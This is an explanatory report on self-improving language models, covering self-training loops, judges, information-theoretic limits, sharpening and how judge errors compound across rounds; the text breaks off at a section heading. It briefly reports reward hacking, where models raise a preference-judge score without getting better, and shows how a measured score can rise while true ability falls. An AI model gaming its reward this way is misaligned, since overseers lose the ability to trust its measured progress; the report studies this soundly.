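# Can self-improving language models pass the limits of their starting data and their judge?

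## How a model is trained on its own outputs, and what a ceiling would be

Self-training means training a language model on its own outputs after they have been sorted by quality. Developers use it because good human-written solutions to hard problems are scarce and expensive, whereas a model can write thousands of attempts. It usually runs as a self-training loop, in which the model produces outputs, a judge selects or scores them, and training on the result yields an updated model that produces the next batch. Each pass through the loop is a round, and the model before the first round is the starting model, or "base model" in papers on reinforcement learning. The loop needs a judge because repeated training on unselected output tends to make a model's writing worse and less varied, a decline that researchers call model collapse.

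Researchers disagree about how far such a loop can go. Some think it only rearranges what the starting model learned from its original data, and that it stops improving at a level set by that data and the judge together. Others think it can produce abilities the starting model did not have.

### What training does to a model's answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the question x and whatever it has written so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a whole answer y gives the probability of that answer:

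p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

A language model has a probability distribution over all the answers it could write to a question, and some of those answers are right. Sampling means drawing an answer from this distribution, and two draws will often differ. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens turn up more often, so the answers vary more. At low temperature the most likely tokens dominate, and greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time.

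Sampling from a model does not change its parameters, but fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do. Fine-tuning adjusts them to make a given set of answers more probable. Reinforcement learning uses scores (rewards) instead of example answers, and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

### One round on one problem

Suppose a model writes eight worked solutions to 17 × 24, which is 408. Three end in 408, four in 308 (a dropped carry) and one in 398.

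A program that compares each result with 408 keeps the three correct solutions. A vote among the samples treats the most common answer as correct, so it keeps the four solutions that end in 308. The model can also reread each solution and label it correct or incorrect. If it approves the three correct solutions and one incorrect one, accuracy rises from 37.5% among all eight solutions to 75% among those kept, before any training. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this difference the generation-verification gap. The gap is negative for the vote because it keeps only incorrect solutions.

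The model is then updated towards a target distribution. Song and colleagues describe this target as the old distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by a weight from the judge, then rescaled to sum to one. If the judge only keeps or discards answers, the weights are 1 and 0. When the judge keeps only exact matches with 408, the target puts all its probability on solutions that end in 408. Actual training moves the model part of the way there, so perhaps five of eight samples are correct in the next round. When the judge is the vote, training pushes the model towards 308, and the next vote will favour 308 even more.

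Reinforcement learning uses the discarded samples as well. In the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model writes 16 solutions per question, and each solution's reward counts only relative to its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

With three correct solutions out of eight, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each correct solution gets about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. Training makes the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and the problem provides no training signal. The model therefore learns only from problems it solves some of the time.

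A real round covers many problems at once, and the model uses the same parameters for all of them. Training on 17 × 24 therefore also shifts its answers to 18 × 23, even though nobody sampled or judged those answers. Much of the later dispute depends on how large this spillover is.

### STaR and what followed

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, built the first well-known loop for training a language model on its own outputs. They started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and gave it a set of problems with known final answers, plus about ten examples of written-out reasoning ("rationales"). In each round, the model wrote one rationale and an answer for every problem, using greedy decoding or something close to it. They kept the rationales that ended in the correct answer. For each failed problem, they gave the model the correct answer as a hint and prompted it for a rationale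 leading to that answer. They added the successful rationales to the training set with the hint removed. They then fine-tuned the original GPT-J, rather than the latest version, on the full collection to limit overfitting, and used the fine-tuned model to write the next round's rationales.

Accuracy on two-digit addition rose from under 1% to 32% after one round. After 16 rounds, overall accuracy on sums of one to five digits was 89.5%, against 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without reasoning steps. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, GPT-J scored 36.6% when it was only shown examples of reasoning, 68.8% after STaR without hints, and 72.5% with them. A version of GPT-3 about thirty times larger, fine-tuned on the answers, scored 73.0%. School mathematics was much harder, and accuracy rose only from 3.1% to 10.7%.

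When the model writes only one solution per problem, training on a correct solution can do little for that problem, because the model already gets it right. Without hints, then, most of the improvement has to come from training on solved problems helping the model with ones it got wrong. The addition runs fit this explanation, since without hints the model stayed poor at n-digit sums until it was good at sums one digit shorter. But Zelikman and colleagues report that the hint-free loop eventually solves no new training problems and so stops improving, which is why they added the hints.

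*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) changed how solutions are sampled. Its method, ReST-EM, randomly samples 32 solutions per mathematics problem and 64 per programming problem, keeps at most ten correct ones for each problem, and uses no hints. Like STaR, it fine-tunes the original model afresh in every round. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers instead updates the latest version of the model after each small batch and draws the next batch from the updated model. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced this approach as "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" and describes it as a simplified form of STaR-like methods. DeepSeek's run took 10,400 training steps with 32 questions in each, and raised the model's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

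The two earlier groups disagree on method but report a similar problem. Zelikman and colleagues found that random sampling at higher temperature produced correct answers from bad reasoning, which made the trained models worse. Singh and colleagues found correct answers from bad reasoning when they used hints. The models differed greatly (GPT-J against Google's PaLM 2), which may fully explain the disagreement. Either way, a judge that checks only the final answer accepts some bad reasoning, and on a question with five options a blind guess passes one time in five.

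Singh and colleagues tested whether repeating the loop works better than running one large round, using PaLM 2-L on MATH, a set of competition problems. One round with three times the usual number of solutions gave 40.3% accuracy, while the ordinary loop reached 41% after its second round and 41.9% after its third. Repetition helped, but by a small enough margin that the result is worth checking on other models.

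### Who judges, and who sets the problems

Self-improvement loops that look similar can differ in what enters them from outside. In their survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) count a loop as self-improvement if it runs without continuous human supervision, and they explicitly allow teacher models, verifiers and other outside components. That definition is reasonable for marking out a field but too broad for the question of limits. STaR's answer key, for example, brings human knowledge into the loop in every round. A closed loop, by contrast, receives no information from outside the model after it starts.

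The judge can be the model itself. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a common precaution in which the model judges each solution several times, and the loop accepts a verdict only if agreement among the judgments passes a set level. This removes noise but not errors that the model makes consistently.

The judge that requires the fewest resources is a vote among the model's own samples. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) gave a model with 540 billion parameters questions without answers, took the majority answer as the label and fine-tuned the model on the solutions that agreed with it. Accuracy on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems on which GPT-J had struggled, rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning by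 rewarding answers that agree with the current majority. *Semantic Voting* (2025) points out that voting requires answers that a program can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it doesn't work for essays. On any one question, voting can also only strengthen the answer that the model already gives most often, as happened with 308.

Another model can also be the judge, typically one trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. DeepSeek used such judges for helpfulness and safety but not for reasoning tasks, because its researchers had seen models learn to raise their scores without getting better (reward hacking). Even for general tasks, they used the preference scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training.

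An exact checker is a program or rule that decides correctness without error. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists where one may be possible: mathematics with a definite result, code with tests, formal proofs, facts in a database, and games with a winner. Proof checkers come close to being exact, but many of the others fall short. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats automated checkers as noisy, with one error rate for accepting wrong answers and another for rejecting right ones. When a checker rejects a right answer, the cause is often formatting. Accepting a wrong answer is more worrying in a loop, because training will make that error more frequent. For example, a program can pass every test in a short list and still be wrong on an untested input.

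The other choice is where the problems come from. Most loops use a fixed collection of problems, with or without answers. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) takes problems from a public collection, discards the supplied answers, and has the model solve the problems and judge its own solutions. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), the model also invents the problems, but an interpreter, the software that runs a program, supplies the answers.

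| Loop | Source of the problems | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| STaR (Zelikman and colleagues) | Fixed set with answers | Answer key |
| ReST-EM (Singh and colleagues) | Fixed set with answers or tests | Answer key, unit tests |
| Huang and colleagues | Fixed set, answers unused | Vote among samples |
| *Self-Verified Distillation* | Fixed set, answers discarded | The model itself |
| *The Frontier Must Grow* | The model | Interpreter |

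The loops in the third and fourth rows are nearly closed because their only outside input is the questions, which people wrote or collected. In the last row, the model writes all the problems itself, but the loop is not closed because each answer carries information that the model may not have had.

### Counting what a model can do

The usual score on a test is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves with a single sample. Pass@k is the share for which at least one of k samples is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used both on 164 programming problems in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Their model, Codex, solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

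To estimate pass@k they draw more samples than they need, n in all, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random choice of k from the n includes a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For the eight attempts at 17 × 24, with three correct, pass@1 is 0.375 and pass@2 is 1 − 10/28, or about 0.64.

Chen and colleagues show three problems on which a single Codex sample succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. On the third, Codex has a 39% chance of at least one success in a hundred samples (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰), and over 99% in a thousand. A model's reach is the set of problems it solves at least once within a stated number of samples, so whether a problem is within reach depends on that number. A training loop that raises the success rate on the third problem from 0.005 to 0.9 makes the model far more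 useful but does not extend its reach at a thousand samples.

One more way of raising scores can look like self-training. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a different, usually stronger, model. The term comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), where a small network learns to match the output probabilities of a large one. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller PaLM 2-S on solutions by the larger PaLM 2-L, and it did better than on solutions of its own. That is good engineering, but as evidence about loops it counts for nothing, because the ability came from next door. (Song and colleagues also use "distil" for a loop's own update step, where no second model need be involved.)

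### Three places where a loop could stop

A ceiling is the level at which a training loop stops improving with a given judge, data supply and test. The term means little unless all three are specified, because a loop that has stalled with one judge may start improving again with a better one.

Song and colleagues show that, in a single round, the gain in true accuracy is at least the generation-verification gap minus whatever the update step loses in copying the selected distribution. They note that this loss is often small in practice. When it is, the guaranteed gain is close to the gap itself, which can vanish for two different reasons.

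If every answer a model samples for a problem is wrong, even a perfect judge has nothing to keep. The model can then learn to solve that problem only if training on other problems carries over to it, or if it gets help such as STaR's hints. The starting model sets this limit. Zelikman and colleagues reached it with GPT-2, an older and smaller model that could not get the loop started even on addition.

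The model may instead produce good answers that the judge fails to recognise. The answers the judge approves are then no more accurate than the original samples, and may be less accurate, so more sampling does not help. Even a judge that is always right about final answers does not assess the reasoning that led to them.

The test may also make a loop seem to stop improving or to keep improving. A model that scores 99% can gain only one more point, however much it has learned. Song and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned model can outscore the distribution it was trained to copy just by putting the same answers into the format the benchmark expects.

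## The argument that a closed loop can gain nothing new

Some researchers argue that a closed loop cannot improve a model at all. Nothing enters such a loop from outside, so on this view training can only rearrange what the model already has. The argument has three premises:

1. A closed loop computes everything it produces from the starting weights and random numbers.
2. Computation cannot add information about the world.
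3. A model can only perform better if it has more information about the world.

The argument assumes that computation adds no information, that a closed loop computes its outputs only from what it started with, and that better performance always takes more information. If all three are true, a closed loop cannot make a model perform better. The first is a theorem. The second is true by definition, though most loops that people call self-improving are not closed. The third is false, because a model can perform better without gaining information.

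### The data-processing inequality

The mutual information I(W; X) is the average number of bits by which seeing X reduces uncertainty about W. Suppose a procedure turns X into Y, perhaps using random numbers, but has no other contact with W. The data-processing inequality guarantees that

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

For example, let W be the result of a fair coin toss and X the report of a witness who is right 90% of the time. The report carries 0.53 bits of information about the toss. If a clerk copies the report and gets it wrong one time in ten, the copy carries only 0.32 bits. A careful clerk could keep all 0.53 bits, but no rewriting can raise that figure, because the clerk has seen only the report.

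Once X is known, Y adds no information about W, so X and Y together carry exactly I(W; X) bits about W. Y alone cannot carry more than both together, so I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X).

In a closed loop, W is the world, X is the current set of weights and Y is the next set. Applying the inequality once per round gives

I(W; θₜ) ≤ … ≤ I(W; θ₁) ≤ I(W; θ₀)

where θ₀ stands for the starting weights and θₜ for the weights after t rounds.

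*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) applies this reasoning to "information-closed" loops, which have no fresh human data, no feedback from an environment and no fixed judge independent of the current model. A frozen copy of the starting model is independent of the current model and, used as a judge, could restore information that later rounds had lost. But because it comes from the starting weights, it could not raise the model's information about W above I(W; θ₀).

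The paper also argues that finite sampling and approximation errors usually destroy some information in each round, so performance gets worse. The loss is plausible, but it doesn't follow that performance falls. A student who forgets some trivia while practising algebra can still get better marks in algebra.

### How closed the actual loops are

The argument doesn't apply to STaR, or to any other loop whose judge is an answer key, a set of unit tests or an interpreter.

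Such a judge can bring in little information. A pass/fail verdict carries at most one bit, so the roughly 5.3 million verdicts in DeepSeek's run (10,400 × 32 × 16) carried at most 5.3 million bits. That is less than a megabyte, or about a novel's worth of plain text. Even a developer who picks the best of 15 rounds by testing each one on problems with known answers brings in up to 3.9 bits (log₂ 15).

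The argument does apply, or very nearly, when the judge is the model itself or a vote among its samples. Those loops can also improve a model. The model trained on its own majority answers got better at GSM8K, with the questions as its only outside input.

In R-Zero, a Questioner model writes the questions, and the most common answer from a Solver model serves as the label. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran this loop for 15 rounds, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with about 4 billion parameters. Accuracy on held-out problems rose until round 4 and later declined. The argument that a closed loop can gain nothing new does not easily explain the early rise.

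Wang and colleagues track these rounds with what they call learnable information gain. They train a small language model on the text from one round and measure how much worse it predicts the text from the next. Unlike the quantity in the inequality, this measures how new the text is compared with the previous round. New text can be false, so a loop could show a positive gain on this measure while its information about the world stays the same or falls.

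### When computation is what the model lacks

The argument holds for some questions. If a laboratory measures the melting point of a new compound after a model's training data ends, and nothing in that data helps predict the result, the model can't work out the melting point by generating more text. Further rounds may make it more confident in its answer, but the answer will still be a guess.

With 17 × 24, the question itself fixes the answer. Someone with unlimited computing power has no uncertainty about it, so in Shannon's sense no information is missing. A model that answers 308 has made a mistake in a computation. (It does have to know what the symbols mean, which is a fact about human conventions that it could not have discovered alone.)

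The inequality limits how much information an ideal reader with unlimited time could extract from the weights, but not how much of that information the model uses when it answers a question. Even *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), which is sceptical of self-improvement, accepts that more computation can improve access to the information in the inputs without exceeding the total.

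The standard example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how AlphaZero started with no human games, only the rules and a learning algorithm, both of which are short to write down. It became superhuman, and its weights take up megabytes. By the usual measures almost no information went in, yet it seems absurd to conclude that the program learned almost nothing.

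AlphaZero is limited evidence about closed loops because its rules engine is an exact checker. The engine correctly determines which moves are legal and who has won, however badly the network plays, so the premise that everything comes from the starting weights doesn't hold. The rules are much too short to contain the chess knowledge in the final network, so most of that knowledge must have come from computation. AlphaZero therefore refutes the claim that better performance always takes more information, but it doesn't show that a language model could improve this way while judging its own essays.

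It is unclear how much of language resembles chess in this respect. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024) considers a system that improves entirely within language, using its outputs as later inputs and never observing the real world. One reason it gives for optimism is that people developed formal mathematics and programming languages within natural language. But these are also the areas where the statement of a problem most often determines the answer. Whether a drug works, or what a customer wants, depends on facts that reasoning can't supply if they are missing from the model's data.

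### Information that a limited computer can use

If the usual measure of information ignores the cost of computation, one can change the measure. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start with a set V of prediction rules that an observer is able to run. They define the observer's uncertainty about Y after seeing X as the lowest average prediction loss that any rule in V achieves:

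H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of E[−log f(Y | X)]

(Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, since no single rule may attain it.) The usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty compared with having no X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information and the data-processing inequality holds. With a smaller V, the inequality can fail.

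Suppose X is a pair of random bits, and Y is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. An observer who can look at only the first bit learns nothing about Y, so the usable information is 0. If a helper replaces the first bit with 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they match, the same observer can predict Y perfectly, and the usable information is 1 bit. The ordinary mutual information between X and Y is 1 bit both before and after the replacement. Xu and colleagues give the example of decryption. An encrypted message and its plain text carry the same Shannon information about the sender's plans, but a reader without the computing power to break the code can use only the plain text.

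A self-training loop can work like the helper. The model spends a lot of computation on a question, by writing out long solutions or by drawing many samples and comparing them, and training then teaches it to produce the result in a single attempt. If V is the set of things the model can do in one attempt, the loop can increase usable information about the answer without any contact with the outside world. But the helper must compute correctly, because swapping the 0s and 1s at random would make the first bit useless again.

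Finzi and colleagues also limit the observer's computing time, but they ask how much structure a dataset contains rather than how well it predicts a chosen target. They consider programs P that assign probabilities to the data X and run within a time limit T. The best program, P*, minimises the sum of two lengths:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the number of bits needed to encode the data using the program's predictions. For the best program, the first term is called epiplexity and the second is called time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the patterns the observer can learn, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to the observer.

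Both can grow through computation. Finzi and colleagues prove this for time-bounded entropy with a pseudorandom generator, a short program that stretches k random bits into n bits that no fast program can tell from random ones. The generator raises time-bounded entropy by nearly n − k bits. This contradicts the idea that computation never creates information for a limited observer, but the new information here is noise, which doesn't help a loop.

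The evidence on useful structure comes from an experiment in which Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the outcome of cellular automata. These are rows of binary cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its own value and its two neighbours'. They used rows of 64 cells, ran each rule for 48 steps and generated datasets of 100 million tokens. The model quickly learned everything about rule 15, which produces simple repeating patterns. It made no progress on rule 30 because it could not distinguish the outputs from random ones. On rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as the model learned more of the structure, and epiplexity was high.

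The rules are almost equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, so neither the length of the generating program nor the amount of computation predicts how much a model will learn. This counts against both the no-gain argument and the hope that a loop will improve if it just generates enough text. Finzi and colleagues also caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task, so learning rule 54 may not help a model with a given task.

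### Sharpening what the model already rates as likely

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) accept that self-training cannot create information but say it can still help. They suggest that models contain "hidden knowledge", meaning that a model can often recognise a good answer more easily than it can produce one. Training can then make the model more likely to produce the answers it already rates highly, a process they call sharpening.

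In the simplest case, the model's rating of an answer is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the whole text. Let y*(x) be the most probable complete answer to question x under the starting model. A new model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives y*(x) a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of questions. (If several answers tie for first place, their probabilities count together.)

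Greedy decoding, which chooses the most probable token at each step, can miss the most probable answer. Suppose a model starts its answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, it chooses equally between two endings, so each full answer has a probability of 0.30. After B, it has only one ending, so that full answer has a probability of 0.40. Greedy decoding starts with A and misses it. Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method is fast for every model.

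One way to sharpen a model is to use reinforcement learning, rewarding each answer by its log-probability under the starting model and applying a penalty of strength β for moving away from that model. Huang and colleagues show that the ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability raised to the power 1 + 1/β. With β = 1, this means squaring every probability and rescaling them to sum to one. In the example above, squaring raises the probability of the answer that starts with B from 0.40 to 0.47, and squaring again raises it to 0.61. Greedy decoding then produces that answer, as it always does when one answer has more than half the probability.

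Now suppose a question has three possible answers, with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and each round squares the current model's probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. If the answer at 0.40 is right, its probability rises to 0.46 and then 0.58. If the answer at 0.35 is right instead, its probability goes to 0.36, then 0.34, and then falls towards zero. It rises slightly in the first round because the weakest answer loses so much, so a test after one round would suggest that the loop was helping.

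Suppose a test has 60 questions on which the favourite is right and 40 on which it is wrong:

| Round | Right answer is the favourite | Right answer is second | Accuracy on the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.35 | 38% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 42% |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 48% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 54% |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 58% |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 60% |

Accuracy rises by 22 percentage points, although no information enters the loop at any stage. It cannot rise above the share of questions on which the starting model's most likely answer is right. (A majority vote has a similar effect on final answers.) But the calculation treats each question separately. In a real model, training on one question shifts the answers to others, which could change some of the most likely answers from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

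Sharpening also depends on how often the model produces its favourite answer. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

C = average over questions of 1 / p(y*(x) | x)

If the favourite has a probability of 0.40 on every question, C is 2.5. If it is one in a million, C is a million, which is also the average number of samples needed before the favourite first appears. For some classes of model, any method that works only by sampling from the starting model and checking probabilities provably needs a number of samples at least proportional to C. This is a serious problem for long answers, because even the most probable text of several hundred tokens may be extremely unlikely. A looser definition, which accepts answers nearly as probable as the favourite, requires much less coverage. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unlikely answers can also avoid the bound,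 but the proof of this requires extra assumptions about the class of models.

High coverage makes a model's most probable answer easy to find, but that answer may still be wrong. Huang and colleagues tested whether more probable answers tend to be better by drawing 50 answers per question from seven models on six tasks and keeping the most probable one. This often beat greedy decoding. For one model, Phi3.5-Mini, they also found that correct sampled answers to MATH problems tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones. These results support sharpening on tasks of this kind, but the pattern is empirical and could fail on problems where a model is more likely to write a common mistake than the correct solution.

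### Why no automatic test can recognise every improvement

Sharpening assumes a way of rating answers. A loop could instead test each updated model as a whole and keep it only if it is better than the last one. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic test can perfectly identify such improvements in general.

The proof treats each model, together with any code it runs, as a program. The test takes the current program p and a proposed replacement q, and must always finish with a decision to accept or reject. It is sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. For simplicity, a program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise.

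Let p be a program with a score of 0, and let q be a program that runs the test on the pair (p, q) and then acts against its decision. If the test accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no improvement, so the test is unsound. If the test rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the test is incomplete. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. Moser and colleagues show that a randomized test doesn't avoid the problem if its error rate is at most one third for every pair, because a deterministic program could simulate every sequence of coin flips and return the more likely decision.

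This is a much weaker obstacle to self-improvement than it sounds. Only the combination of soundness and completeness is impossible, since a test that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. A test can miss infinitely many improvements and still accept a long series of real ones. Moser and colleagues say that their theorems do not rule out self-improvement and do not cover a test that consults a human.

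The proof also depends on programs being able to run for any length of time. If the score counts only what a program does within a time limit, and the list of proposals is finite, the test can run every proposal and choose correctly. Then q no longer defeats the test, because it can't run the test inside itself within the limit. Real training loops have time limits and finite budgets, so they fall under this case.

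A score measured with a time limit can still mislead, because it may differ from the score that matters. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates to a program that is tested on ten tasks. The first version solves all ten but takes too long on each, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task for it to count, but breaks its solution to another. After five updates, the measured score has risen to 5 and the true score has fallen from 10 to 5. The measured scores were correct under the time limit, but an occasional check with a longer limit would reveal the loss.

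### When self-modification loses its statistical guarantee

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study a system that changes what it can represent, for example by adding modules or memory. Each change may help the system fit the available data better but leave it less able to generalise.

Their measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. For points on a line, classifiers that use the sign of a polynomial of degree d have a VC dimension of d + 1. With degree 99, such a classifier can fit any labels on 100 different points, even labels assigned by coin flips, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it has learned anything. A system that raises the degree whenever its own measure of success improves may never stop raising it.

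Wang, Dorchen and Jin consider all the classifiers that the system could reach under its own rule for making changes. They prove that the system can be guaranteed to learn from a limited number of examples, whatever the distribution of the data, if and only if this set has a finite VC dimension. They also give a rule that preserves the guarantee, under which the system accepts a change only if error on separate validation data falls by a set margin and the new class of classifiers stays within a family chosen in advance.

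With high probability, each accepted change then lowers the true error by at least some amount τ. This gives a ceiling on the number of changes:

number of accepted changes ≤ (starting error − lowest error possible in the family) / τ

If the starting error is 30%, the lowest possible error is 10% and τ is one percentage point, the system can accept at most 20 changes. It may stop much earlier, since it rejects improvements smaller than τ.

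The theorem is of little use for the loops in this report, most of which train a model of fixed size. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has a finite number of possible settings, so its VC dimension is finite and the condition holds automatically. But this only shows that the VC dimension is at most 112 billion, a bound much too large to yield a useful guarantee. Learning could still succeed without the guarantee, because the guarantee has to cover every possible distribution, including ones that no model will ever meet.

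The theorem also assumes that examples come independently from one fixed distribution, but a self-training loop changes its training data in every round. The validation data comes with correct labels, so a loop that follows the rule is not closed. Wang, Dorchen and Jin count the examples a system needs, not the time it takes to compute with them. Their limits therefore do not address gains that come from computation, such as those from sharpening or AlphaZero's self-play.

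## How good a judge has to be

A judge can make many mistakes and still improve a model, but it has to approve right answers more often than wrong ones and keep doing so as the model's answers change. The second requirement is the hard one, because the self-improvement loop removes the mistakes the judge can spot and leaves the ones it can't.

### The gap and the relative gap

Let A(f) be the accuracy of a model f, averaged over the questions in a test, and let f|g stand for the same model's answers after a judge g has selected among them. The generation-verification gap of Song and colleagues is then

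gap(f, g) = A(f|g) − A(f)

When a model judges its own answers, g is f.

This measure makes strong models look like poor judges, because they have little room left to improve and their few remaining mistakes are probably subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also divide the gain on each question x by the largest gain possible on that question, and average the results:

gap_rel(f, g) = average over x of [A_x(f|g) − A_x(f)] / [1 − A_x(f)]

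When the model judged its own solutions to 17 × 24, the gap was 37.5 points out of a possible 62.5, a relative gap of 60%.

If a share p of the answers is right, and the judge accepts a share a of the right answers and a share b of the wrong ones, then

accuracy among accepted answers = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

Accuracy after filtering is higher than p exactly when a is greater than b. A judge that throws away half the right answers can therefore be very useful. With p = 40%, a = 50% and b = 10%, accuracy rises to 77%.

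### Errors that the judge never catches

The formula covers one round. Over many rounds, it also matters which wrong answers the judge accepts. As an invented example, suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, 55% are wrong in ways the judge often catches, and 5% are wrong in ways it cannot detect. The judge accepts 80% of the right answers, 30% of the detectable errors and 80% of the undetectable ones. Suppose also that retraining copies the accepted answers perfectly, so the model's answers in the next round have the same mix.

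| Round | Right | Detectable errors | Undetectable errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 55% | 5% |
| 1 | 61% | 31% | 8% |
| 2 | 76% | 15% | 9% |
| 3 | 84% | 6% | 10% |
| 4 | 87% | 2% | 11% |
| Limit | 89% | 0% | 11% |

The loop stops at 89% because the judge accepts right answers and undetectable errors at the same rate. There are eight right answers for every undetectable error at the start, and selection never changes that ratio, so accuracy can't exceed 8/9. A judge that accepted only 10% of the detectable errors would get the loop there faster (77% after one round), but the limit would still be 89%.

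The outcome is worse if the judge accepts undetectable errors slightly more often than correct answers. Suppose it accepts 90% of them and everything else stays the same. Accuracy rises to 60%, 74%, 80% and 81% over the first four rounds, then declines. By round 22 it is below the initial 40%, and the share of answers that are undetectable errors approaches 100%. On the starting model's outputs, one judge accepts 34% of all wrong answers and the other 35%, so testing them before training would give little reason to expect such different results.

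In real training, what a model learns from one question can carry over to others, so practice on easy sums might remove some errors that the judge would have missed. But some evidence suggests that judges do worse as models improve. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors by automated checkers. In one of them, a judge working without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. This compares different models rather than rounds of one loop, but the trend is in the same direction as in the example.

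### Which models can judge their own answers

Song and colleagues measured the gap in several families of open models, including Qwen, Llama and Yi. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and then judged them by giving a probability that each answer was correct, by writing out its reasoning and then a score, or by comparing answers in pairs as in a knockout tournament.

On GSM8K and MATH, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute, at least when models reasoned in writing and then gave a score from 1 to 10. Song and colleagues conjecture that it rises in proportion to the logarithm of that compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend. When one model judged another's answers, the gap grew with the capacity of the judge and shrank with the capacity of the model that wrote the answers. A small model judging a large one sometimes produced no gain.

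Small models mostly could not improve by judging themselves. For Qwen-1.5 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, among others, the gap was zero or negative with nearly every method, even though they solved some of the problems. One exception was Qwen-2 0.5B, which gained 3.4 points with the probability method. The 72-billion-parameter model in the same family gained 2.4 points, but it had less room to improve. These figures use the cut-off score that worked best for each method. Choosing that score requires some problems with known answers, so a closed loop would have to guess it.

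Different judging methods also lead to different mistakes, so combining them can help. Qwen-2 1.5B gained 5.3 points with the probability method, 2.8 with written scores, and 7.7 when an answer had to pass both. In the invented example, a second judge would raise the ceiling if it caught some of the errors that the first could not detect. Adding more models of the same kind may help much less. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models used as judges were worth only about two independent votes, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

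There was almost nothing to gain on trivia. Song and colleagues tested Qwen-2 models on 3,610 factual questions from Natural Questions. The 72B model answered only 41% correctly, which left plenty of room to improve, but its gap was at most 0.3 points. No model in the family had a gap as large as one point. A likely explanation is that checking a name or a date requires the same memory as producing it.

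Sudoku should be much better suited to self-judging, because solving a large grid is hard and checking one is easy. On 288 puzzles of size 4 × 4, the results for Qwen-2 were:

| Model | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.7% | −0.1 points |
| 1.5B | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7B | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72B | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

Accuracy almost tripled among the answers the largest model kept, but the other models gained nothing. Checking a filled-in Sudoku grid takes only a few comparisons, yet the 7B model could not do it reliably enough to help. A model may therefore be bad at checking a problem that is easy to check in theory. After seeing the results, Song and colleagues suggested that this happens because models see many worked checks of mathematics in their pretraining data but few of Sudoku. That explanation remains untested.

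### Recognising a fact without being able to recall it

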